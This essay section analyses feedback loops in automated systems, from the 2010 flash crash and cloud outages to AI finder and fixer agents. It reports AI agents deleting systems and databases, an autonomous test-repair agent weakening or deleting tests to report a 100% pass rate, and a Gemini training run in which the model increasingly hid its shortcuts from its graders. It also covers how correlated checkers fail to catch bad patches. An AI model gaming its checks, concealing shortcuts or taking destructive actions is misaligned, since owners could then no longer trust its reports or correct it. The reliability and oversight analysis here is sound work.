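### Other explanations of the 2010 crash

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, objected that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging, that they made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that its markets had functioned properly. But a full day's volume is a poor comparison for a sale that took 20 minutes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never accepted buyers' existing bids and so could not have pushed the price down directly. However, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the seller's records and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

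Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on *fragmentation*, where trade in the same shares is split among a dozen exchanges and other venues. Traders called arbitrageurs normally connect these venues by buying a share where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices on different venues diverged shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that follows the same index. The fund company sold most of its E-mini contracts after the connection between the two markets broke, and the poor prices cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million.

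The paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes this evidence as "suggestive". Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that measures of fragmentation help explain the extreme price moves. The sell program may still have been a cause, and fragmentation may explain why it did so much damage. The program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while the price was recovering. Heavy selling alone was therefore not enough to make the price fall. The price also depended on how many buyers were willing and able to respond.

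In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, misleading other traders by placing orders he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that the joint report's explanation was sufficient to account for the crash without Sarao.

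Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted their data, then returned once the labels showed which reports were old. Alternatively, the rush of trading may have slowed the reporting. Aldrich and colleagues treat the finding as preliminary, but it raises the possibility that stale data helped cause the crash.

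According to IESE Insight's summary, Cespa and Vives add a more general mechanism, in which a shortage of liquidity can make itself worse when traders cannot see the overall flow of orders. All these accounts are compatible to some extent, and nobody can rerun the day without the sell program to see which is right.

### October 2014: a crash with no single trigger

US government bond prices also moved sharply and then reversed on 15 October 2014, but they rose before they fell, and no single large buyer or seller was to blame. A bond's yield is the return it pays at its current price, so the yield falls when buyers push the price up. Starting at 9:33 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then returned to 1.99% in the next five. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) reports that staff from five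 public bodies investigated and found no single cause and no news that explained the move.

An hour earlier, retail sales had been reported as slightly weaker than economists expected, which would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. Instead, the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were buying bonds to close those bets, which probably explains some of that reaction. But investors' holdings changed little between 9:33 and 9:45, so this buying doesn't explain the round trip.

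During those 12 minutes, banks and automated trading firms both tried to limit their risk. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time some offered few bonds or none. The automated firms kept their prices close together but offered smaller quantities. Both responses were sensible for the firms concerned, but between 9:30 and 9:45 the standing orders for ten-year bonds were only about 20% of the usual quantity. Trading volume was six to ten times its average, which made trading look unusually easy.

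The automated firms made most of the trades that pushed the price up and then down, but as a group they also supplied many of the orders on the other side. Some firms also traded with themselves. *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'* (Jaswal, 2015) puts self-trading at 14.9% of trading in ten-year bonds and 11.5% in the matching futures. A surge of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the price rose and fell. The New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview* says it is unclear whether the slowdown or the self-trading contributed. Self-trading was also common on other days, when nothing went wrong.

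Trading volume and standing orders have diverged again. On 7 April 2025, after new US tariffs, E-mini volume was 99% above its recent average, while the quantity of standing orders was down 68% from the week before. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* argues that standing orders are also a misleading measure, and that how far trades move the price is a better one. CME has an interest in making its market look healthy, but the argument is sound because new orders can quickly replace filled ones.

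### Do trading halts help?

The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders time to think and also interrupted automatic selling. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software paused trading when these orders would have pushed the price outside an allowed range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction at a single price, which gave new buyers a chance to trade with the waiting sellers.

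The price recovered almost immediately, and the joint report attributes much of the recovery to the pause. But the labels on delayed trades changed shortly after the pause, and Aldrich and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. They suggest that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

The 2014 bond crash makes the pause look less essential. The main platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a large price move), yet the price still reversed within minutes. In 2010, the pause applied only to futures. More than three minutes after the E-mini resumed trading, Accenture's shares fell to one cent, so halting one part of a connected system did not protect the rest.

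China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a badly designed trading halt can do harm. Under a new rule, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

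They said the halts had not caused the fall but had a "magnet effect", meaning that investors sold sooner because a halt was near. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash today. A fall of 7% would stop trading until tomorrow, so the investor sells now. Each sale pushes the index closer to 7%, which gives the next investor more reason to hurry. The halts, like the damping rule for internet routes, were a safeguard against one feedback loop that may have created another.

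The evidence for this is only suggestive. China's currency was also falling that week, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Share prices fell further later in the month, after the halts were no longer in use.

The United States has a similar rule with wider spacing. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. In March 2020 the index hit the 7% limit on four days but never reached 13%, although it closed 12% down on one of them. The halts may not have calmed anyone, but there was no rush to the second limit like the one in China. The spacing may explain the difference, since when trading resumed in China, investors were only two percentage points from a halt that would last the rest of the day.

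### What carries over to finders and fixers

The sell program's mistake would be easy to repeat in software repair. Suppose a finder searches hardest wherever code has changed recently, and the fixer edits the code after every report. Each edit then prompts more searching, which leads to more reports and more edits. Both agents would look productive even if they were passing the same few flaws back and forth, as the fast traders did with contracts. The Lacrosse system in DARPA's competition had 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, so a raw count can greatly overstate how many flaws were found. Counting the distinct flaws closed for good would give an owner a better measure of progress, just as the fast traders' holdings were more informative than their trading volume.

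One inference from the markets is that similar fixers could also cause trouble by reacting to the same signal. If thousands of companies run them, one public report may set them all off at once. That is useful if each fixer correctly patches its own copy of a program. But if they all send patches to the same small open-source project, its maintainers can review only a limited number, much as the intermediaries in 2010 would hold only 6,000 contracts. A false report would be worse, because all the fixers would make unnecessary changes at the same time.

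Slower interactions between automated systems give people time to intervene, but only if someone is watching. Nobody could have stepped in during the 14 seconds when fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, and even 45 minutes was long enough for the trading firm Knight Capital to lose over $400 million in 2012. Repairs are slower than trades, since building and testing a large program can take half an hour. But the Amazon pricing programs took a whole day over each round, and the price still passed $1.7 million before a customer noticed.

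Software has nothing like a market's common price, which lets people profit from correcting errors. When a share worth $40 trades at one cent, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, and those purchases push the price back up. The people with the most to gain from noticing a bad patch may be attackers, who would rather it stayed. The quick recoveries of 2010 and 2014 are therefore no reason to expect a damaged codebase to recover by itself. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 2010, but a company can't undo the theft of its customers' data.

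Pausing is also riskier for a defender than for traders. A five-second trading halt does most traders little harm, and it stops everyone on that exchange. A company can pause its own finder and fixer, but the attacker's agents keep working. A fixed rule for pausing may even help the attacker. An attacker who knew that a fixer shut down after 20 failed repairs in an hour could send it 20 false findings that it could not repair, then attack while it was off.

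## How can automatic recovery and rollback make a failure worse?

Automatic recovery in computer systems can make a failure worse, just as a trading halt may speed up the fall it is meant to prevent. Cloud companies run software that detects faults and automatically restarts programs, moves work to spare machines or reverses an update. This software usually ends a problem before customers notice, but in several well-documented outages it did much of the damage.

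### How an old plan erased an address

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a cloud database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed across AWS's Northern Virginia region. Disruption continued until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a conflict between two copies of the same program. Both copies changed shared records with nobody checking each change, much as an unsupervised finder and fixer would, although they were not AI agents.

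A customer's program reaches DynamoDB by looking up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. The entry has to change often because DynamoDB uses many load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote new plans listing the load balancers to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. The copies worked independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

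The outage began when one Enactor became unusually slow:

1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began working through a list of addresses. It kept having to retry.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result was now out of date.
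4. The second Enactor finished its round by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

The deletion emptied the directory entry at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, so programs that needed a new connection could not find DynamoDB. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not restore the entry. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m.

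The slow Enactor acted on stale evidence, like a fixer that edits code because of an old test report. Checking again just before each change would have made the mistake much less likely. If the clean-up had been blocked from deleting a plan in use, DynamoDB would have been left with an old list of load balancers, many of which probably still worked. Running three Enactors protected the service if one failed, but it also allowed two of them to conflict.

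### Health checks that removed working machines

Restoring DynamoDB did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a manager program that keeps a lease on each physical server. The program has to check each server every few minutes to keep the lease, and the checks depend on DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m.

At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to re-establish the servers' leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit new requests and restart the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

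The next failure came from a backlog of network settings. New virtual machines went into service before receiving their settings, and some failed their *health checks*, which are automatic tests of whether a machine or program is working properly. Healthy equipment would fail one check and pass the next, so the system kept removing it from the directory and putting it back.

This switching gave the health-check system more work and slowed it down. The delays triggered automatic *failover*, which moves traffic away from equipment that appears to have failed. Failover took working machines out of service, leaving some customers' applications without enough capacity for their traffic. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. Engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

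Other automatic systems also spread the failure. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led to the shutdown of machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' small programs, while EC2 could not reliably start replacements. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, software tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired. No new machines were available, so the clusters got stuck partway through replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main event ended.

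AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Suppose ten machines each run at 60% of capacity, and false alarms affect five of them. Removing all five would push the others to 120%, so they would begin to fail for real. A limit of two would leave eight machines running at 75%. The limit lowers the gain of the failover system, but if the five alarms were genuine, it would leave three broken machines in service.

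AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault. Outsiders can't check AWS's account against the logs, but it is detailed and unflattering to the company.

### GitHub's database failovers

A machine can also fail a health check because it is busy, not broken. This happened at GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, in September 2012, a few weeks after it installed a cluster of three database servers. One server was the master, which handled most of the work. If it failed its health check, management software would give that role to another server. *GitHub availability this week* (GitHub, 2012) describes the result.

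On 10 September a routine change to the structure of the database put unusually heavy load on the master. The master failed its health check, so the software made a second server the master and stopped the database on the first. But the second server had a cold cache (it had not yet loaded frequently used data into memory), so it responded slowly and the site's normal traffic soon overloaded it. When it failed its health check too, the software switched back to the first server. An engineer then turned off all health checks and automatic failover, and the site slowly recovered as the cache filled.

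Turning them off blocked a step that would have set the standby server to copy data from the new master, so by the next morning the standby was returning wrong results. When the engineer tried to turn the automation back on, the management software crashed. The cluster split into two groups that rejected each other's messages, and the out-of-date standby became the master of its group. For seven minutes, 16 private code repositories were accessible to people outside their teams. The two outages caused 1 hour and 46 minutes of downtime and another hour of very poor performance.

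GitHub concluded that anyone on its operations team would have answered "a resounding no" if asked whether to carry out these failovers. From then on, the software could switch the master only when a person told it to.

Other companies had seen longer cycles. Matsunobu (2012), in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*, describes cases where heavy load made the master unreachable and the software switched to another server. Each new master had a cold cache and was slower than the last, so the software kept switching. Matsunobu, who wrote a failover tool for the same kind of database, recommends that software not start a failover just because a server has too many connections, and not repeat a failover.

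GitHub later returned to automatic failover with a different tool. GitHub (2016) explains that the company expected recovery within 30 seconds, that a person would take too long to wake up and repair a failed master, and that "Flapping is unacceptable." The 2012 outages are therefore a good argument against letting software act on one health check under heavy load, but a weaker one against automatic recovery in general.

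### Why a system stays down after the cause has gone

In the AWS outage, DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 a.m., but the EC2 manager stayed stuck until engineers stepped in. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this kind of problem a *metastable failure*. A temporary trigger overloads a system, and a *sustaining effect* inside it keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

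Charapko (2024) gives an example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. After a brief spike in traffic, it stays overloaded until the normal load falls below 500. Retries could produce these numbers. If the spike slows the server and every customer's program sends each request a second time because the first got no prompt answer, the usual 750 requests become 1,500, and the server stays slow after the spike has passed. It can catch up only when the original requests fall below 500 per second, so that the doubled total is below 1,000.

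Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, call this server *vulnerable* at 750 requests. It copes well on ordinary days, perhaps for years, but a large enough trigger can push it into lasting overload. Below 500 requests it would be *stable*, meaning it would recover from temporary overload by itself.

Companies choose to run vulnerable systems because these systems cost much less. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a system receives 3,000 requests per second, but its database can handle only 300. This works because a cache answers 90% of the requests. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times as many as it can handle. GitHub's second server was in a similar position when it took over with a cold cache.

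Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers had to reduce the load directly in over 55%. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Companies also mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the count doesn't show how often metastable failures happen. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

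Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and others had long known of similar problems. But these failures are still hard to predict. The EC2 collapse came four years later at one of the world's most experienced cloud companies.

A metastable failure can also appear as oscillation. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, and if the signal stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

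After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became too busy to send their signals. The manager put those servers to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake up. When the replacements woke, so few servers were active that they also became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

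The manager and the servers each responded to a disturbance in a way that disrupted the other, like the finder and fixer that were stable alone but not together.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that issues the same commands but delays each sleep command until the replacement servers are awake. If a server takes three minutes to wake and the manager waits one minute before it treats a signal as missing, the delay must be longer than four minutes. They proved that this prevents the oscillation in a simplified model of the platform, but do not report a trial on the platform itself. A monitor could perhaps treat security patches similarly, leaving a faulty patch in place until a better one is ready, but customers would have to put up with the fault in the meantime.

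### Knight Capital and the danger of old code

Reversing an update can be riskier than it looks, because the rest of the system may have changed since the earlier version worked. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how this happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had written new code to let its customers join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code ran on eight servers that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to market. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

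A technician copied the new code to seven of the servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, the seven handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag switched on Power Peg. That function had originally stopped once it filled a customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the code that counted shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

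Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem". In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. In its order, the SEC did not say how much of the loss came after the removal.

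People made this decision, but an automatic monitor set to reverse the latest update when something went wrong would probably have done the same. The update was the most obvious thing to suspect, and the old version had caused no trouble the day before.

Knight also had evidence that could have led to a better diagnosis. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Its main tool for monitoring risk fell behind during heavy trading, so some of its reports that morning were inaccurate.

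### When a rollback reopens a security flaw

A *cascading rollback* causes further failures or rollbacks in things that depended on the reversed change. Knight's seven servers depended on the new code to give the flag its new meaning, so removing that code made them fail.

Rolling back a security patch adds another danger because it restores a known flaw. Suppose a web service accepts uploaded files, and its parser crashes on files that lack a closing bracket. A fixer writes a patch that rejects such files. But the service's health check uploads a test file that was mistakenly written without a closing bracket. The patched program correctly rejects the file, the health check fails, and a monitor rolls back the patch. The finder then reports the flaw again.

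Assume that the finder takes 10 minutes to find the flaw, the fixer takes 20 to write the patch and 15 to deploy it, and the monitor reverses it after another 15. Assume also that the patch protects nothing until deployment ends and that the reversal is instant. The cycle then takes an hour:

| Minutes | Activity | Can an attacker use the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The finder searches the code and reports the flaw | Yes |
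| 10–30 | The fixer writes and tests the patch | Yes |
| 30–45 | The fixer deploys the patch | Yes |
| 45–60 | The patch runs until the monitor reverses it | No |

The service is exposed for 45 minutes of every hour, or 18 hours a day. Each day the finder reports 24 real flaws, the fixer closes all 24, and the monitor records 24 successful recoveries. An owner who looked only at those totals would probably think all three were working well.

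If $F$, $P$ and $D$ are the times to find, patch and deploy, and $R$ is the time until reversal, the exposed share is

$$\frac{F+P+D}{F+P+D+R}$$

A faster fixer helps only a little. If it saves its patch and redeploys it instead of rewriting it, $P$ falls to zero and the cycle takes 40 minutes. The service is still exposed for 25 of those minutes, or 62.5% of the time, and it now switches versions more often. A faster monitor increases exposure, although quick rollback is normally desirable. If the monitor reverses the patch after 5 minutes instead of 15, the exposed share rises from 75% to 90%.

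In this example, the health check was wrong and the patch was fine. If the patch had broken uploads, the service would have been insecure for 45 minutes and broken for the other 15, so it would never have been both secure and working.

The cycle may also help attackers. Suppose an attacker can see the patch when deployment ends at minute 45 and needs 30 minutes to turn it into an attack. The attack is ready at minute 75. The monitor reversed the patch at minute 60, and the next deployment does not finish until minute 105, so the attack works for 30 minutes in the second hour and 45 minutes in every later hour. If nobody outside the company knew of the flaw beforehand, deploying and then reversing the patch may have done more harm than never writing it.

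### A second patch that depends on the first

Suppose the first patch added a function that checks whether a file is complete, and the fixer used the same function in a second patch, for a flaw in the program that displays files. When the monitor reverses the first patch, it removes the function. The display program still calls the function, so it crashes. Its own monitor then reverses the second patch, and both flaws are open again because of one badly written test file.

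The second flaw is harder to close again because its patch can't work until the first patch is back. The first patch is in place only from minute 45 to minute 60. If the second patch also takes 15 minutes to deploy, it is ready just as the monitor removes the first, so the second flaw stays exposed.

Deploying the second patch in 5 minutes would protect the display program for 10 minutes of every hour. A third patch that depended on the second and also took 5 minutes would give 5 minutes of protection, and a fourth would give none. Each added patch is therefore less useful than the one before, even if all of them are correct.

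The records would also be misleading. The log for the second patch shows a crash every hour, so a fixer could easily blame that patch and rewrite correct code. To find the real cause, somebody would have to trace the crash to the missing function, then to the first patch, and then to the test file.

Rollbacks can cause harm even when they do not reopen a flaw. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that rolls back a healthy copy of a service, reducing capacity just as demand rises. It argues that generating a plausible repair is now easier than deciding whether it is safe enough to carry out.

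Some AI systems already reverse changes without human approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes one for running large computer networks. It saves each device's settings before changing them and restores them automatically if a follow-up check fails or measures of health fall too far. Before acting, it estimates how many services and customers a failed action would affect, and it passes the riskiest cases to a person. These are sensible precautions against outages, but measures such as speed and error rates rarely show whether a rollback has reopened a security flaw. A system that relied on those measures alone could keep reversing a patch and record each reversal as a success.

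### Have AI operations agents caused this cycle?

Several outages since 2025 have involved AI agents that run computer systems, but none of the incidents described here shows an agent deploying a patch, reversing it, finding it missing and deploying it again.

The best-known incident happened at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had an outage.

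Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames user error, saying somebody had given the tool the wrong access permissions. It says the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and it denies a second AI-related outage that the newspaper reported. The two explanations are partly compatible, since an agent can carry out a bad choice only if its permissions allow it. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. In both accounts, the agent took one destructive action and did not repeat it.

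The same is true of an April 2026 case in which a coding agent called Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

A case from Australia comes closer to a loop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recall the people and equipment already on the road. However, the bot was repeating its own error, and no second agent was undoing its work. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes an experimental agent that operated a cloud service through its web pages and, after an early mistake, often got stuck in "a loop of repeated failures".

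Within about a week in November 2026, outages disrupted US banks, airlines and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI had found. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

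Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in an interview that companies were patching so fast that they had less time for testing, and warned of more trouble in the coming months (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Others quoted by Forlini disagree about what this means. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls it a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees it as a phase that will pass once companies have repaired the underlying flaws.

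These outages are good evidence that a rushed patch can break a working service, which is the first step of the cycle. In the reports, no bank rolls back a patch and then finds the same flaw again. People also approved and installed many of the patches. Bank of America alone had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws exposed by an Anthropic model. Staff who reverse a patch by hand normally know which flaw they have reopened, but an automatic monitor may lack that information.

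The full cycle may be rare so far because few companies let an agent act on live systems. Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. An agent with those limits could misdiagnose a fault but could not keep reversing a patch.

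Companies may not keep such limits for long. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, describes agents that help smaller teams find the causes of incidents and patch faster. Some engineers want to go further and let agents repair whatever they can before calling a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases. But Hochstein also predicts an incident in which the agents' repairs make an outage worse and people have to fight the agents as they keep intervening. The engineers would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed since, while the agents were still making changes.

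## Can finders and fixers come to suppress findings?

Suppressed findings are harder to detect than agents that keep undoing each other's work, because the logs show those agents' changes. When a finder stops reporting flaws that are still in the code, the only visible change is a shorter list of findings. Successful repair also shortens the list, so the owner can't tell the difference unless someone plants known flaws and checks whether the finder reports them.

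*Suppression of findings* is any process that stops reports of real flaws without repairing the flaws. It can happen without any agent intending it. A fixer may remove the signal that the finder looks for, both agents may miss the same kinds of flaws, or the scoring may reward them for not reporting flaws. *Collusion* is suppression that lasts because both the finder and the fixer score better when a flaw goes unreported.

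### Fixers that remove the warning

A fixer that hides a crash without repairing its cause leaves the finder with nothing to report. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that did something similar to its own tests. The system tested the screens of a large business application without human help. One agent chose features to test, others planned, wrote and ran the tests, and the last one rewrote any test that failed. The tests covered buttons and menus, not security flaws, but the last agent could edit the checks used to judge its work, so the study is a useful warning about fixers that can do the same.

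Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days and sorted the tests into ten families. In seven families, the system got every remaining test to pass, after 3.4 repair attempts on average. In two of those seven, it did so by weakening the tests.

In one family, a test required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth attempt, the agent rewrote the test to accept almost any nonzero, nonempty value, so 4 or 500 would also have passed. In the other family, a navigation test kept failing, and the agent deleted it on the seventh attempt. The final report then gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. Without these two families, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

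The remaining three families never converged, but only one was a long loop. It went through 113 consecutive reports without producing a test that could run, because one agent kept writing sensible plans that the next failed to turn into code. The other two families had six reports each and no recorded retries, so the three-in-ten figure overstates how often the repairs got stuck in a loop.

The study covers one application, Lee alone classified the outcomes, and the raw logs are not public. Rewriting tests was also the agent's job. A security fixer doesn't normally need permission to edit the tests used to check its patches, and a fixer without that permission could not have used either shortcut. It could still hide a symptom in the program itself, as the patches that capped an infinite loop did.

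A fixer's own notes can reveal such shortcuts. If the fixer writes that it capped a loop without finding the cause, a reviewer can follow up. An owner who dislikes shortcuts might penalise the fixer for every such note, but the fixer would then probably write fewer of them.

Google accidentally trained a model to mention its shortcuts less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more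 common.

If those figures all describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. Anyone who judged the model by how often it admitted to shortcuts would have thought it had improved a lot. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The experiment was small, did not feed into any released model, and did not involve security repairs. Google gives it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

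### Two checkers with the same blind spot

An owner who distrusts one checker can add another. Suppose two checkers each pass 10% of bad patches. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 1% of bad patches, since $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. But two agents may have *correlated errors*, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would predict. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of bad patches that each checker passes, then

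$$P(\text{both pass a bad patch}) = f_1 f_2 + D$$

where $D$ is the excess due to correlated errors. If $D$ is five percentage points, the checkers jointly pass 6% of bad patches, six times as many as the owner expected. Researchers often report the correlation $\phi$ instead, which is

$$\phi = \frac{D}{\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}}$$

For two checkers that each pass 10% of bad patches:

| Excess $D$ (percentage points) | Correlation $\phi$ | Bad patches that pass both, per 1,000 |
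|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 60 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, the checkers pass exactly the same bad patches, so the second one adds nothing.

Gao and colleagues measured this excess in their study of forced revisions. They had three models judge all 2,700 revised programs, set each model to accept 70% of the programs, and compared the judgements. Two sizes of the Qwen model had a correlation of 0.641 and an excess of 6 percentage points. The reported error rates imply that each passed roughly 10% of the incorrect programs, so about 7% were passed by both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. But the 95% interval for the excess runs from 0.1 to 13.3 points, so the true excess could be close to zero.

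Choosing an unrelated model did not solve the problem. The third model, DeepSeek-Coder, comes from another developer, and its errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger Qwen model. But it was a much worse checker and passed more than half of the incorrect programs. By the formula above, the pair would have passed about 6%, nearly as many as the two Qwen models.

Correlated errors also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, the equivalent number is about 2.1.

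*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Better models may therefore not check each other as well as an owner hopes, although they also make fewer mistakes. Some of the agreement could also come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer would then appear to make the same mistake.

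*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

An owner who runs several finders and accepts only what most of them report could lose many real findings this way. Security has an advantage over law here, because the owner can accept a finding that comes with a proof of vulnerability even if no other finder reports it. The vote therefore matters most for flaws that are hard to prove, such as a missing permission check.

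Searching again won't reveal flaws that the finder and fixer both fail to recognise. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a finder misses 10 of them. If the misses are random, a second search will leave about one undetected. But if six of the ten are of a kind the underlying model can't recognise, those six will remain however often the finder searches. A fixer built on the same model may keep adding flaws of that kind.

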